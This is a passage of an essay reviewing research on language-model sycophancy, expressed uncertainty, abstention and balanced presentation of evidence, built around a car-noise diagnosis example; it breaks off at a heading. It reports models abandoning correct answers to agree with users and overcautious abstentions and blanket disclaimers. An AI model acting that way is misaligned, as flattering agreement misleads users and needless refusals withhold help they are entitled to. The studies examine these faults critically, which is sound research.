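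They call switching after unanimous samples "pure sycophancy" and the rest "uncertainty-driven conformity". The labels follow psychologists' distinction between people who go along with a group to keep the peace and those who do so because the group may know better. Neither label is well supported, because the suggestion was always wrong. Switching could never help, and the test cannot distinguish a model that weighs suggestions sensibly from one that accepts anything when in doubt. The wording "Consider this alternative option" is also not an assertion, and sounds more like an examiner's hint.

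A model that switches away from an answer it gave in every sample isn't necessarily being sycophantic, since it may have been only moderately confident in that answer. The design can also lead the user to suggest the model's own first answer. If the model's favourite among the ten options is wrong, the final suggestion, chosen at random from the nine wrong options, has a one in nine chance of being that favourite, which the four-option version had left out. A model that switches to it is returning to its original answer. In the version that always suggested the model's most frequent wrong answer, the suggestion would match the model's favourite whenever that favourite was wrong.

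Uncertainty also explains less of the switching than the paper's title suggests. Excluding every question on which the samples disagreed lowers the average switch rate in diagnosis only from 31.3% to 29.0%.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two quantities that a switch rate combines. The lead is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one in log-odds, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. The model can switch only if the push is at least as large as the lead. They tested 13 versions of small open models at successive stages of training. When they put "I think the answer is B" before the question, the lead was several times larger for firmly held answers than for loosely held ones, but the push differed by at most a factor of two or three. This suggests that uncertainty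 makes switching more likely mainly because the lead is smaller.

A fairly steady push from the user's suggestion is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, since a given likelihood ratio adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting credence. Suppose the driver says "bearing" and the likelihood ratio is 2. An assistant that gives the tyre a probability of 0.5 and the bearing 0.4 should switch to the bearing, but one that gives them 0.8 and 0.15 should stay with the tyre. A sensible model would therefore switch more often when it is uncertain. A model that gave every suggestion five times the weight it deserved would do the same, so the pattern alone is weak evidence for or against sycophancy.

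Yao and colleagues found that models with conversational training adopted the user's wrong answer on 61–100% of questions they had got right when the suggestion came after the model had answered, as it does in MUSE, against 12–52% when it came first. Every version of OLMo-2 that they could test this way gave up all of its most firmly held answers. A suggestion that overturns a near-certain answer as easily as a hunch isn't functioning as evidence, and Yao and colleagues call this compliance. So some of what Guo and colleagues saw after unanimous samples was probably sycophancy.

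### The user's opinion against anyone else's

If a model changes its estimate because someone has expressed an opinion, it should change it by about as much whether that person is the user or a third party, unless the user is better placed to know. Atwell and colleagues built BASIL around this comparison. They asked models for the probability of an outcome in three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a prediction from a third party who had a common first name, and with the same prediction from the user, written as "I". The tasks were to forecast how a conversation would end, to judge whether an action was moral, and to judge whether behaviour would be acceptable in a given country.

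They measured the change in log-odds between conditions, for example:

log(p_user / (1 − p_user)) − log(p_third / (1 − p_third))

Here p_user is the model's probability after the user's prediction, and p_third is its probability after the third party's. GPT-4o mini moved by 0.323 when a third party made the prediction and by 0.075 more, or 0.398 in total, when the user made it. With natural logarithms, that is like going from a credence of 0.40 to 0.48 for a third party and to 0.50 for the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved less, by 0.152 in total, of which 0.069 was the extra movement for the user. A third party had no clear effect on the smallest model, a Llama with one billion parameters, but the user's opinion would have taken it from about 0.39 to 0.68.

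All six models shifted further toward a view when the user stated it than when a third party did. That is hard to justify on these tasks, because the user knew no more than the third party. In the car example, the same gap might be reasonable. A small gap doesn't show that a model defers appropriately, since it may give far too much weight to everyone's views.

BASIL's second measure compares a model's stated probability with the one it should have reached given its other answers. The researchers ask the model for its prior probability of an outcome, and for the probability of a piece of evidence if the outcome happens and if it doesn't. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior consistent with those answers. The model's Bayesian error is the distance between this posterior and its stated probability.

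Deferring to the user sometimes reduced the model's error. Where GPT-4o mini had already moved too far on the evidence, deferring increased its error by 0.097, but where it hadn't moved far enough, deferring reduced the error by 0.104. Over all cases the two effects nearly cancelled. Something similar could happen with the car. Suppose the driver reports that the hum gets louder when steering left, which should raise the assistant's credence in a bad bearing from 0.40 to 0.82, but the assistant raises it only to 0.60. The driver adds "so it's definitely the bearing", and the assistant goes up to 0.75. The driver's conclusion rests on the steering test and adds no evidence, yet the assistant is now closer to the right credence. Atwell and colleagues regard such cases as two faults that happen to offset each other, and don't count them in sycophancy's favour.

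Part of this result is arithmetic, since an estimate that is already too high must become less accurate if the user's opinion raises it. The experiment adds the size of the effects and shows that models which had moved too little did not usually overshoot by enough to cancel the gain. A more serious difficulty is that the consistent posterior reflects the evidence but not the user's opinion, so any movement from it towards the user counts as error, even movement the opinion would justify. This is hard to reconcile with Atwell and colleagues' own premise that opinions are evidence.

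### Updating on whatever the prompt contains

Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is less about users than its name suggests. On their account, models revise their answers in response to all sorts of claims in the prompt, and sycophancy occurs when they give too much weight to a user's unsupported claim.

In one experiment, four models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna) received questions they could answer correctly, along with a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The models followed the user somewhat more often than "a friend", but far less often than a professor, a textbook or several agreeing sources. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually sided with the source. In most models, a user's report that a lookup tool had returned an answer had nearly as much influence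 as the tool itself, which suggests that users can easily give a bare opinion more weight by attributing it to a tool.

Models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%, as they should. The likelihood ratio is a rough measure of how much weight each source deserves. On a ten-option question, a source that is right 20% of the time and spreads its errors evenly has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / (0.8/9), or 2.25. The ratio is 9 at 50% accuracy and 81 at 90%. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the suggested one 0.02, it should switch only for the 90% source. Switching to a wrong answer is therefore sometimes the correct response to the stated accuracy, and adoption rates alone can't show whether the models gave each source too much weight or too little.

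The private-grader test checked for approval-seeking. The researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would ever see it. Both times, they said the score depended only on correctness. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers about equally in both cases. The models were not ignoring the instructions, because they could say who would see the answer, and the researchers gave them a side task whose best choice depended on it.

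This is decent evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to please the audience in front of them. Approval may still play a part, because training on people's preferences could leave a habit of agreeing regardless of who is watching. Yao and colleagues' results suggest something similar, at least in conversation. Models trained only to predict text mostly kept their answers when the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and every version with further training dropped them more often.

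Two findings fit the updating account less well. Shapira and colleagues also tried prompts such as "I really want the answer to be B". A wish isn't evidence about whether B is true, but Llama-3.1-8B deferred to it on 58% of the main test questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 74%. Yao and colleagues found that the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse any answer, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's recommendation. Some apparent deference may just be a model repeating a letter it has recently seen.

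### Statements and questions

The wording of a prompt affects sycophancy even when the claim stays the same. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) started with 40 yes-or-no questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They turned each into ten statements, some plain, some beginning "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some about what "the user" believes. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times, and two grader models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

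Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to statements scored higher by a reported 24 percentage points. Among the statements, those beginning "I am convinced" drew the most sycophancy and plain assertions drew the least. "I believe" drew more than "the user believes". Scores were low overall, with a median of 1.

The researchers then tried having a model rephrase the statement as a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic", and it worked best when a separate model did the rephrasing and passed on only the question. *Ask Don't Tell*, an April 2026 summary from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends that developers put an instruction to rephrase in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). It also advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead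 of saying they believe X.

The scoring covers flattery and validation as well as agreement, so a reply can score high without making the claim seem more likely. The rephrasing also removes information. This matters little when the topic is pasta, since one more person's taste is hardly evidence. But "Is the noise the wheel bearing?" omits the fact that someone who has heard the car thinks it is. The reply is then close to the baseline answer, which is useful, but a good assistant would also weigh what the driver said. Shifting further toward the user's view when they say "I am convinced" could be reasonable too, if people who say it are right more often, though nobody could check this on questions without an agreed answer.

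### The cost of giving way less

Training an assistant to give way less to every user can reduce sycophancy, but it can also make the assistant give good evidence too little weight. Suppose an assistant multiplies its odds by 13.5 on a lay driver's word and by 20 on a mechanic's, when the right factors are 2 and 8. A remedy that shrinks every shift in log-odds to about 27% of its size corrects the driver's factor to 2, but it also cuts the mechanic's to 2.2. The word of a mechanic who has heard the car then raises the assistant's probability from 0.40 to only 0.60, when it should rise to 0.84.

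Shapira and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions would have corrected a mistake, so Opus 5 also rejected many corrections.

The other half of the suggestions would have introduced an error, so the figures don't show that Sonnet 5 is the better model either. A model would get half of these questions right whether it never changed its answer or accepted every suggestion. Ideally, a model would treat a credible source very differently from a bare opinion. For Opus 5, the difference was six points.

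Differences between models could reflect how readily each one changes its answers, so the researchers also compared each model with itself before and after trying to make it less sycophantic. They used system prompts that warned only about users and, for the open models, a method that adjusts the model's internal activity. Deference to users and openness to credible sources fell together, with a correlation of 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

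In the pruning experiment, the researchers looked for the cause of sycophantic answers inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely those answers would become if w were set to zero. The estimate is −w · ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic answers, which rises as the answers become less probable. The researchers averaged this estimate over 512 examples, excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

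On held-out questions with the same style of prompt, Llama gave way 38% of the time, down from 57%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location made no difference. General abilities, including learning a new labelling scheme from examples in the prompt, were nearly unchanged, but useful updating was impaired. The next table shows how far an assertion moved each model's log-odds towards the asserted answer.

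| Assertion | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source corrects a mistake | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama the pruning removed 35% of the harmful shift and 53% of the useful one, which is a bad bargain. In Qwen it removed 42% and 25%. The starting values are striking as well. A shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds by about 270, which on a four-option question would suit a user who was right 99% of the time. (Because it comes from token probabilities, the figure is only a rough guide.)

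When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the selected weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, and selecting for factual recall gave 1% or less. The two behaviours rely on some of the same weights, but most of the selected weights differed, so it may be possible to change one behaviour without the other.

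*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reaches a similar view using a two-turn test. The test distinguishes between abandoning a right answer when the user merely pushes back and correcting a wrong one when the user supplies evidence. The paper treats the problem as one of selectivity, so a remedy should reduce the first behavior without impairing the second.

Some evidence suggests that models can defer selectively. One of Shapira and colleagues' system prompts told the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing. With this prompt, Llama gave way to a user who merely expressed a wish 4% of the time instead of 58%, but still followed a user who offered a reason 79% of the time, down from 90%. However, the prompt also lowered Llama's accuracy on trivia questions from 62% to 37%. Yao and colleagues suggest that a good model would keep a firm answer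 against a bare objection, trust a credible source over a discredited one, and yield more readily when it was less sure. None of their 13 models did all of this, but each part of it appeared in some model. Qwen2.5 Instruct, for instance, gave up nearly all of its loosely held answers when the user named an alternative, but only about a quarter of its most firmly held ones.

Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a user's claimed expertise or confidence should get, saying it depends on the assistant's role and the stakes. Guo and colleagues propose that an assistant for physicians should accept correction readily and one for patients should resist it. That seems too coarse, because a patient who says "it's my gallbladder" may be giving almost no evidence for that diagnosis, yet still knows better than any physician that "it hurts most after I eat."

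## Stating uncertainty

A useful statement of uncertainty includes how likely the claim is, why the assistant is unsure and what would settle it. If a driver says a wheel bearing is causing a hum, an assistant could write: "I think it's slightly more likely than not that the bearing is the cause. A worn tyre makes a similar hum, and I can't tell which it is from a description. You could try a long bend at a steady speed. If the hum gets louder when you steer one way, it's probably the bearing."

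The suggested test may be more useful than the estimate. With the earlier figures, and assuming the driver hasn't tried the bend yet, the assistant's credence would rise from 0.57 to 0.90 if the hum changed and fall to 0.31 if it didn't.

Other cautious-sounding replies convey much less:

| Reply | How likely? | Why unsure? | What would settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply above | A bit better than even | A tyre sounds the same | A bend at steady speed |
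| Hedging: "It could well be the bearing, though other causes are possible and these things can be tricky." | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing offered |
| Blanket disclaimer: "Yes, that's the bearing. I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so please consult a professional." | Apparently near certain | AI in general is fallible | A mechanic, as for any question |
| Abstention: "I can't diagnose that." | Withheld | Withheld | Nothing offered |

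One way to spot hedging is to check whether the same reply would fit if the assistant's credence were 0.2 or 0.8, as "It could well be the bearing" would. A blanket disclaimer has a similar defect, because it accompanies right and wrong answers alike and so can't help users tell them apart. Users may also stop noticing it. One reason to express doubt in the answer itself, according to Kim, Liao and colleagues in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), is that people might overlook a warning at the side of the screen or in introductory material.

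If the assistant abstains, the driver learns that its confidence is below some threshold, but not that the fault is probably one of two parts. This loss of useful information adds up over many questions, because models are only moderately good at telling which of their answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model must withhold more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Abstention makes more sense when the assistant knows almost nothing useful, such as when the driver asks about a part the assistant has never come across. Even then, the assistant can say so and suggest who would know.

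### Numbers, phrases and ranges

People disagree widely about what words for probability mean. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies have found that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People agree only slightly more about "likely". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites a 1967 study in which "likely" meant 72% on average and a 1982 study in which the middle half of the readings ran from 55% to 85%.

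Some of the disagreement comes from what people already believe about the event. They take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. A driver who thinks bearings fail often may therefore take "it's possible" to mean a higher probability than a driver who has never heard of one failing. "It might seize on the motorway" may also sound more probable than "it might squeak", even if the assistant means the same by "might" in both. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes research in which people translated negative phrases into numbers less precisely than positive ones, so "probably the bearing" may be clearer than "unlikely to be the tyre".

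Developers can set a scale in advance that matches phrases to levels of confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes the average probability readers assign to each of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", and uses these averages to choose a phrase that fits the model's confidence. This makes the assistant's wording consistent, but readers haven't seen the scale and still interpret the same phrase differently.

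A number avoids that ambiguity, but Kim and colleagues note that people often find numerical probabilities hard to understand, that even experts misread them, and that many people prefer words. "57%" also looks like a measurement, when the assistant has only guessed at how reliable drivers are. "A bit better than even, perhaps 55 or 60%" seems a sensible compromise, since it is more precise than words alone and makes clear that the numbers are rough.

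A range can show how much evidence supports an estimate. An assistant whose 50% estimate is based on repair records for 1,000 similar cars could say "between 47% and 53%", while one with hardly any records might say "anywhere from 20% to 80%". But the driver may think "20% to 80%" is the range of expert opinion, or remember only the end that suits them. It is probably clearer to give one figure and add "I have very little to go on".

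### Internal and stated confidence

Careful wording about uncertainty helps only if it matches the model's own confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that confidence models convey to users. They tested GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and took each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities. They then showed 301 people 40 answers each, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

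People who read the models' ordinary explanations ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking answers by the models' internal confidence gave the correct order 75–78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out most of the information the models had about their own errors. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were.

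In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People's confidence followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long, fluent account of how bearings wear out could therefore cancel the effect of an opening "I'm not sure".

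The researchers then kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This simulates an honest assistant, but nobody in the study used one. The benefit is also limited, because the wording can't convey more information than the model has. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* puts the corresponding ranking figure for realistic factual questions at 70–85% across methods and models.

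A user's assertion may widen the gap between an assistant's stated confidence and other measures of its confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) predicted that when a user argued for a wrong answer, a model's stated confidence would rise but an estimate taken from its internal activity would not. Stated confidence instead fell by 0.17. In exploratory work, different measures of confidence responded to different parts of the user's message. If that holds more widely, an assistant that becomes less sure after a user asserts a view may be reacting to being contradicted as much as to any evidence the user offers.

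### What people do with expressed doubt

Kim and colleagues ran the best-known trial of uncertainty expressed in words. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Some participants had no AI, and the rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. One group saw only answers that expressed no uncertainty. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or "It's not clear, but it seems".

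| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal version ("it's not clear") had smaller effects that could have been chance. The first-person wording led more people to blame the system's own limits (20.7% against 7.4%), while the impersonal wording led more to blame conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). An assistant can use this difference to say why it is unsure, because "I don't know this model of car" and "nobody can tell from a sound" call for different next steps.

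The gain in accuracy should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers added expressions of doubt to answers at random. "I'm not sure" was no more common on wrong answers than on right ones, so it could help only by making people more cautious about all answers. In the first-person group, doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3 points where the system was right and raised it by about 8 where it was wrong. If those rough figures held elsewhere, random doubt would do more harm than good for any assistant that was wrong less than about a quarter of the time, so such an assistant would need to express doubt mainly on answers that were likely to be wrong.

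Even when an assistant expresses doubt in the right places, users may not make better decisions. In the matched trials of Steyvers and colleagues, people judged the model's reliability better but answered no more questions correctly. They knew little about the questions themselves, and when they overruled the model they were right only 33% of the time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study with the same pattern, in which people struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. By contrast, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report that well-calibrated confidence scores improved accuracy by 20% among 184 people solving logic puzzles, where someone who doubts an answer can work through it again.

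These results suggest that doubt helps mainly when the user has another way to find out. Kim's participants could search the web, and those who saw answers with first-person doubt reported doing so more often (34% of the time, against 23% for plain answers). The driver can try the bend or have the tyres checked. This is a strong reason for the assistant to say what would settle the question, which hedging and disclaimers usually leave out.

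The effect of stating uncertainty also depends on which part of the answer it applies to. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting its errors. A single indication for the whole answer lowered their confidence in their own final answers. When relations within the answer were marked, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They may have taken the marks to mean that somebody had already checked the answer.

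### Whether doubt moves a mistaken user

A driver who is wrongly certain about the bearing may ignore "I'm not sure" and order the part. Some evidence supports this worry. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment with 377 people in which an AI recommendation left their beliefs unchanged 78.6% of the time. The 32 people who never changed a belief started out more confident than the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people's confidence in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, averaged about 5.9 when the AI was certain and 5.5–5.7 when it wasn't.

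Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions on a 100-point slider before and after reading an AI reply. Hedged replies still persuaded people, moving them 10.6 points towards the AI's position on average, compared with 15.6 for plain replies and 13.2 for emphatic ones. People with strong initial beliefs, who may most need to reconsider, moved least.

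But an unsure assistant often has little reason to move the driver far. Under Upco, a driver who is 90% sure would drop only to 86% on hearing the assistant's baseline credence of 0.40. If the driver instead tries the bend and the hum doesn't change, their confidence falls from 90% to 75%. It can be reasonable for a driver to respond only slightly to "I'm not sure", and an assistant that wants to correct a mistake does better to give a reason or suggest a test than to sound more doubtful.

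An unqualified answer may also create certainty in users who had none. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy restored that willingness only slightly. If an assistant simply says "it's the bearing", a driver who was only wondering could become certain.

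### Trust and satisfaction

Expressing doubt can make people less willing to use an assistant. In the study by Kim and colleagues, willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5 when it expressed doubt in the first person, but not when it did so impersonally. Beliefs about whether the system was trustworthy hardly changed. Participants had good reason to want to use it less, because it was wrong half the time and people without it did better than people who saw its answers with no doubt expressed.

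Users react worse to abstention. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 replies. Everyone saw correct and false answers, and most also saw a few refusals. Participants liked correct answers best. They recognised the false answers as less accurate but still preferred them to refusals. Developers who train models on such ratings therefore risk rewarding a guess over an honest "I don't know".

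When two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding that the system had found too little information or conflicting information raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. That is still low, but the reasons were only a few words long and offered no next step. The refusals didn't lower people's overall rating of the system, so a user annoyed by one reply won't necessarily distrust the assistant. But refusing didn't lead people to rate the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

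In interviews reported in *Learning from AVA* (2026), users were split over an assistant for policy and development research that declines to answer when its sources don't cover a question. Some valued this or took it as a cue to rephrase. Another warned that after enough such replies, "I'm just going to go and use Google." A user who is that frustrated will find a more confident answer elsewhere. This is a drawback of expressing doubt, and another reason to offer something alongside it.

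### Doubt in every reply

If an assistant always expresses doubt, users may learn to ignore it, with good reason. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right. If it expresses doubt about 25 of them, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones, its doubtful answers are right 40% of the time and the rest 93%. If it instead expresses doubt about 85, including 19 of the wrong ones, its doubtful answers are right 78% of the time. That is almost the same as its overall accuracy, so users learn little about an answer from seeing it marked as doubtful.

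The experimental evidence is limited. When Nahar and colleagues raised the number of refusals from two to four, giving a reason no longer clearly affected satisfaction. Kim's participants saw doubt expressed in half the answers and still responded to it, but only over eight questions, far fewer than they would ask in months of daily use.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "alert fatigue", in which clinicians who receive many computer recommendations accept fewer of them. The paper's own experiment suggests that constant advice can be tiring even when it is good. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with help from an AI. One group was told that the AI would advise selectively, and it showed them "No advice available" on two of the earlier decisions, chosen at random. On the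 last two decisions, people in this group who considered themselves financially skilled accepted the AI's advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those in the group that always got advice. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

The skilled users who had experienced abstention also reported less mental effort. This supports saying less, at least to people who think they know the subject. But their confidence in the AI's recommendations didn't rise, so this isn't evidence that they took the abstentions as a sign of good judgement. With the driver, an assistant should express doubt only where it would change what the driver does. It can give the usual tyre pressure plainly and say "I can't tell" about the hum.

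### "I don't know" as silent assent

When a driver writes "it's definitely the bearing" and the assistant replies "I don't know", the assistant has neither agreed nor objected. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that people in a conversation are entitled by default to take silence after an assertion as acceptance, because conversation is cooperative and a listener who silently rejects a claim risks misleading the others. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, replies that silence has too many causes to justify this inference. People may be saving their objections for something more important, unable to object safely, or just tired, and others usually can't tell which. Even if Lackey is right that people aren't entitled to infer acceptance, they may still do so. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence reconsidered*, describes Goldberg's further claim that a silent person should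 expect others to infer acceptance.

Most of Lackey's excuses don't fit an assistant, which has no errands to run and no boss in the room. A driver could therefore reason that it would have mentioned another likely cause if there were one. Suppose the driver is 90% sure of the bearing, and expects a reply that names no other cause 90% of the time if it is the bearing but only 20% of the time if it isn't. A bare "I don't know" then raises the driver's confidence to almost 98%. (The figures are invented, but any driver who expects to hear about rival causes will move in that direction.)

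The danger is greater when "I don't know" answers a question other than whether the user is right. If the driver asks "how long will this bearing last?" and the assistant says it doesn't know, the diagnosis goes unquestioned, and both sides carry on as though they had agreed on it. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) argues that models should not silently accept a user's false assumptions. It cites a comparison in which dialogue written by models was 77.5% less likely than human conversation to include grounding acts, which speakers use to establish what they both accept.

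Direct evidence on how users interpret "I don't know" is scarce. Wu and colleagues found that people misidentified which side the AI had taken in 9.8% of trials, even though it always took one, so a reply that takes no side presumably leaves more room for misreading. The assistant can prevent much of this by stating what it doesn't know and naming the alternative. If a user blames a wheel bearing, for example, it could say, "I don't know that it is the bearing. It could also be a worn tyre, and how long you have before it needs fixing depends on which it is."

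## Presenting the evidence on both sides

An assistant that tells the driver "it could also be a worn tyre" has begun to make the case against the driver's claim. A full two-sided reply gives the strongest considerations for and against the claim and says how much each one should count. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) measure this with the weight of evidence. For a claim h and an observation x, it is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

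woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

A positive weight supports the claim and a negative one counts against it. Weights can be added if the observations are independent once the cause is known.

Suppose the driver who blames the wheel bearing drives round a long bend, and the hum gets louder when the car steers left. On the earlier (invented) figures, that has a likelihood ratio of 7, or a weight of 2.8 bits. The driver also finds that a front tyre is unevenly worn. If 20% of cars with a bad bearing have a tyre like that, compared with 50% of cars with some other fault, the ratio is 0.4 and the weight is −1.3 bits. The total is 1.5 bits, which raises the assistant's credence from 0.57, its level after hearing the driver's opinion, to 0.79. The assistant might write, "The hum gets louder when you steer left, which is unusual with other faults and points to the bearing. But your front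 tyre is unevenly worn, and that can make the same noise. The steering test is stronger evidence, so it's probably the bearing, but it's worth having someone rule out the tyre before you pay for a new bearing."

This kind of reply is most useful when the user can weigh the evidence better than the assistant can. Le and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each weight by a factor, γ, for how much the reader thinks the observation matters. A doctor looking at a picture of a mole might set γ to 0 for dense hair, because it has no bearing on the diagnosis. The driver might do the same for the tyre, having fitted it second-hand last week, months after the hum began. Without the tyre's −1.3 bits, the credence goes back up to 0.90. The assistant had no way of knowing the tyre's history, but the driver could correct the estimate because the reply listed the tyre separately.

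### False balance

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one of them. In the best-known study of it, *Balance as bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff analysed how four leading US newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They concluded that the newspapers' norm of balanced reporting had helped public discussion diverge from scientific discussion. The habit seems to have faded, since the science journalist Mooney reports that a later Boykoff study found the US media no longer doing it.

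Giving both sides equal time can also hide a difference in expertise. In one of Maxwell Boykoff's examples, a 2009 CNN segment on whether global warming "even exists", the host introduced a founder of the Weather Channel as one of two top climate experts (University of Colorado, 2011). An assistant would make a similar mistake if it set a manufacturer's bulletin about faulty hubs against an anonymous forum post without saying which deserved more trust.

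*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) found that three small open models did not fall into false balance when users doubted settled science. When users sounded sceptical about climate change, Llama-3.1-8B used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. On vaccines, though, the same model rebutted myths less firmly when the user was sceptical. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) tested seven chatbots on conspiracy theories and found that all of them tended to reply with facts, but two also gave the theories some credibility by treating them as one side of a debate.

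An unsure assistant can misrepresent its own credence even when there is no consensus to misrepresent. If its credence in the bearing is 0.79, it shouldn't make the tyre sound as likely. It also shouldn't hedge by listing points on both sides instead of giving a judgement, as in "Bearings hum, but so do tyres, and there are many factors to consider."

Arguing against the user by reflex is a different fault. Suppose the driver blames the bearing and the assistant lists objections, but it would have objected to the tyre if the driver had blamed that instead. Like a sycophantic assistant, it is choosing its evidence according to what the user said.

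### Evaluative AI

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that tools that help people make decisions should give evidence instead of recommendations. Miller imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then defends the advice. Prudence hardly ever gives an opinion, but asks what you propose and offers evidence for and against it. Miller calls this second approach *evaluative AI*. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

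The tool first narrows the options. The person then picks one, sees the evidence for and against it, and either decides or moves on to another. Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

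Miller worries mainly that people tend to fixate on recommendations or ignore them, whether or not the recommendations are right. Evidence against a first idea may be especially valuable. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on one option did poorly and those who kept an open mind about all of them did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A driver who says "it's the bearing" has already jumped to a conclusion, so the assistant can help look for evidence against it.

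Le and colleagues tested evaluative AI with 302 people, who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence behind it. The other saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. The second group agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often (53% of the time, compared with 74%), but disagreed with its correct ones more often (24%, compared with 18%). The second group's probability estimates were slightly more accurate overall.

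The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any method that makes people follow the model less. If the model had been right more than about three-quarters of the time, hiding its predictions would have lowered accuracy, even if everyone who resisted a wrong prediction had picked the right price. Showing the evidence also didn't protect people when the evidence was misleading. For one house, it pointed so strongly to the wrong price that every participant who saw it chose that price.

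Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no clear gain in accuracy when 290 people solved word puzzles with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. But recommendations made people accept an answer on less evidence, while people who saw only the evidence kept roughly the same standard as people with no AI. Miller accepts that evaluative AI takes more effort and recommends it for decisions that matter and that people have time to think about. Unlike choosing a brand of windscreen wiper, deciding whether to replace a bearing probably qualifies.

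### Hearing one side or both

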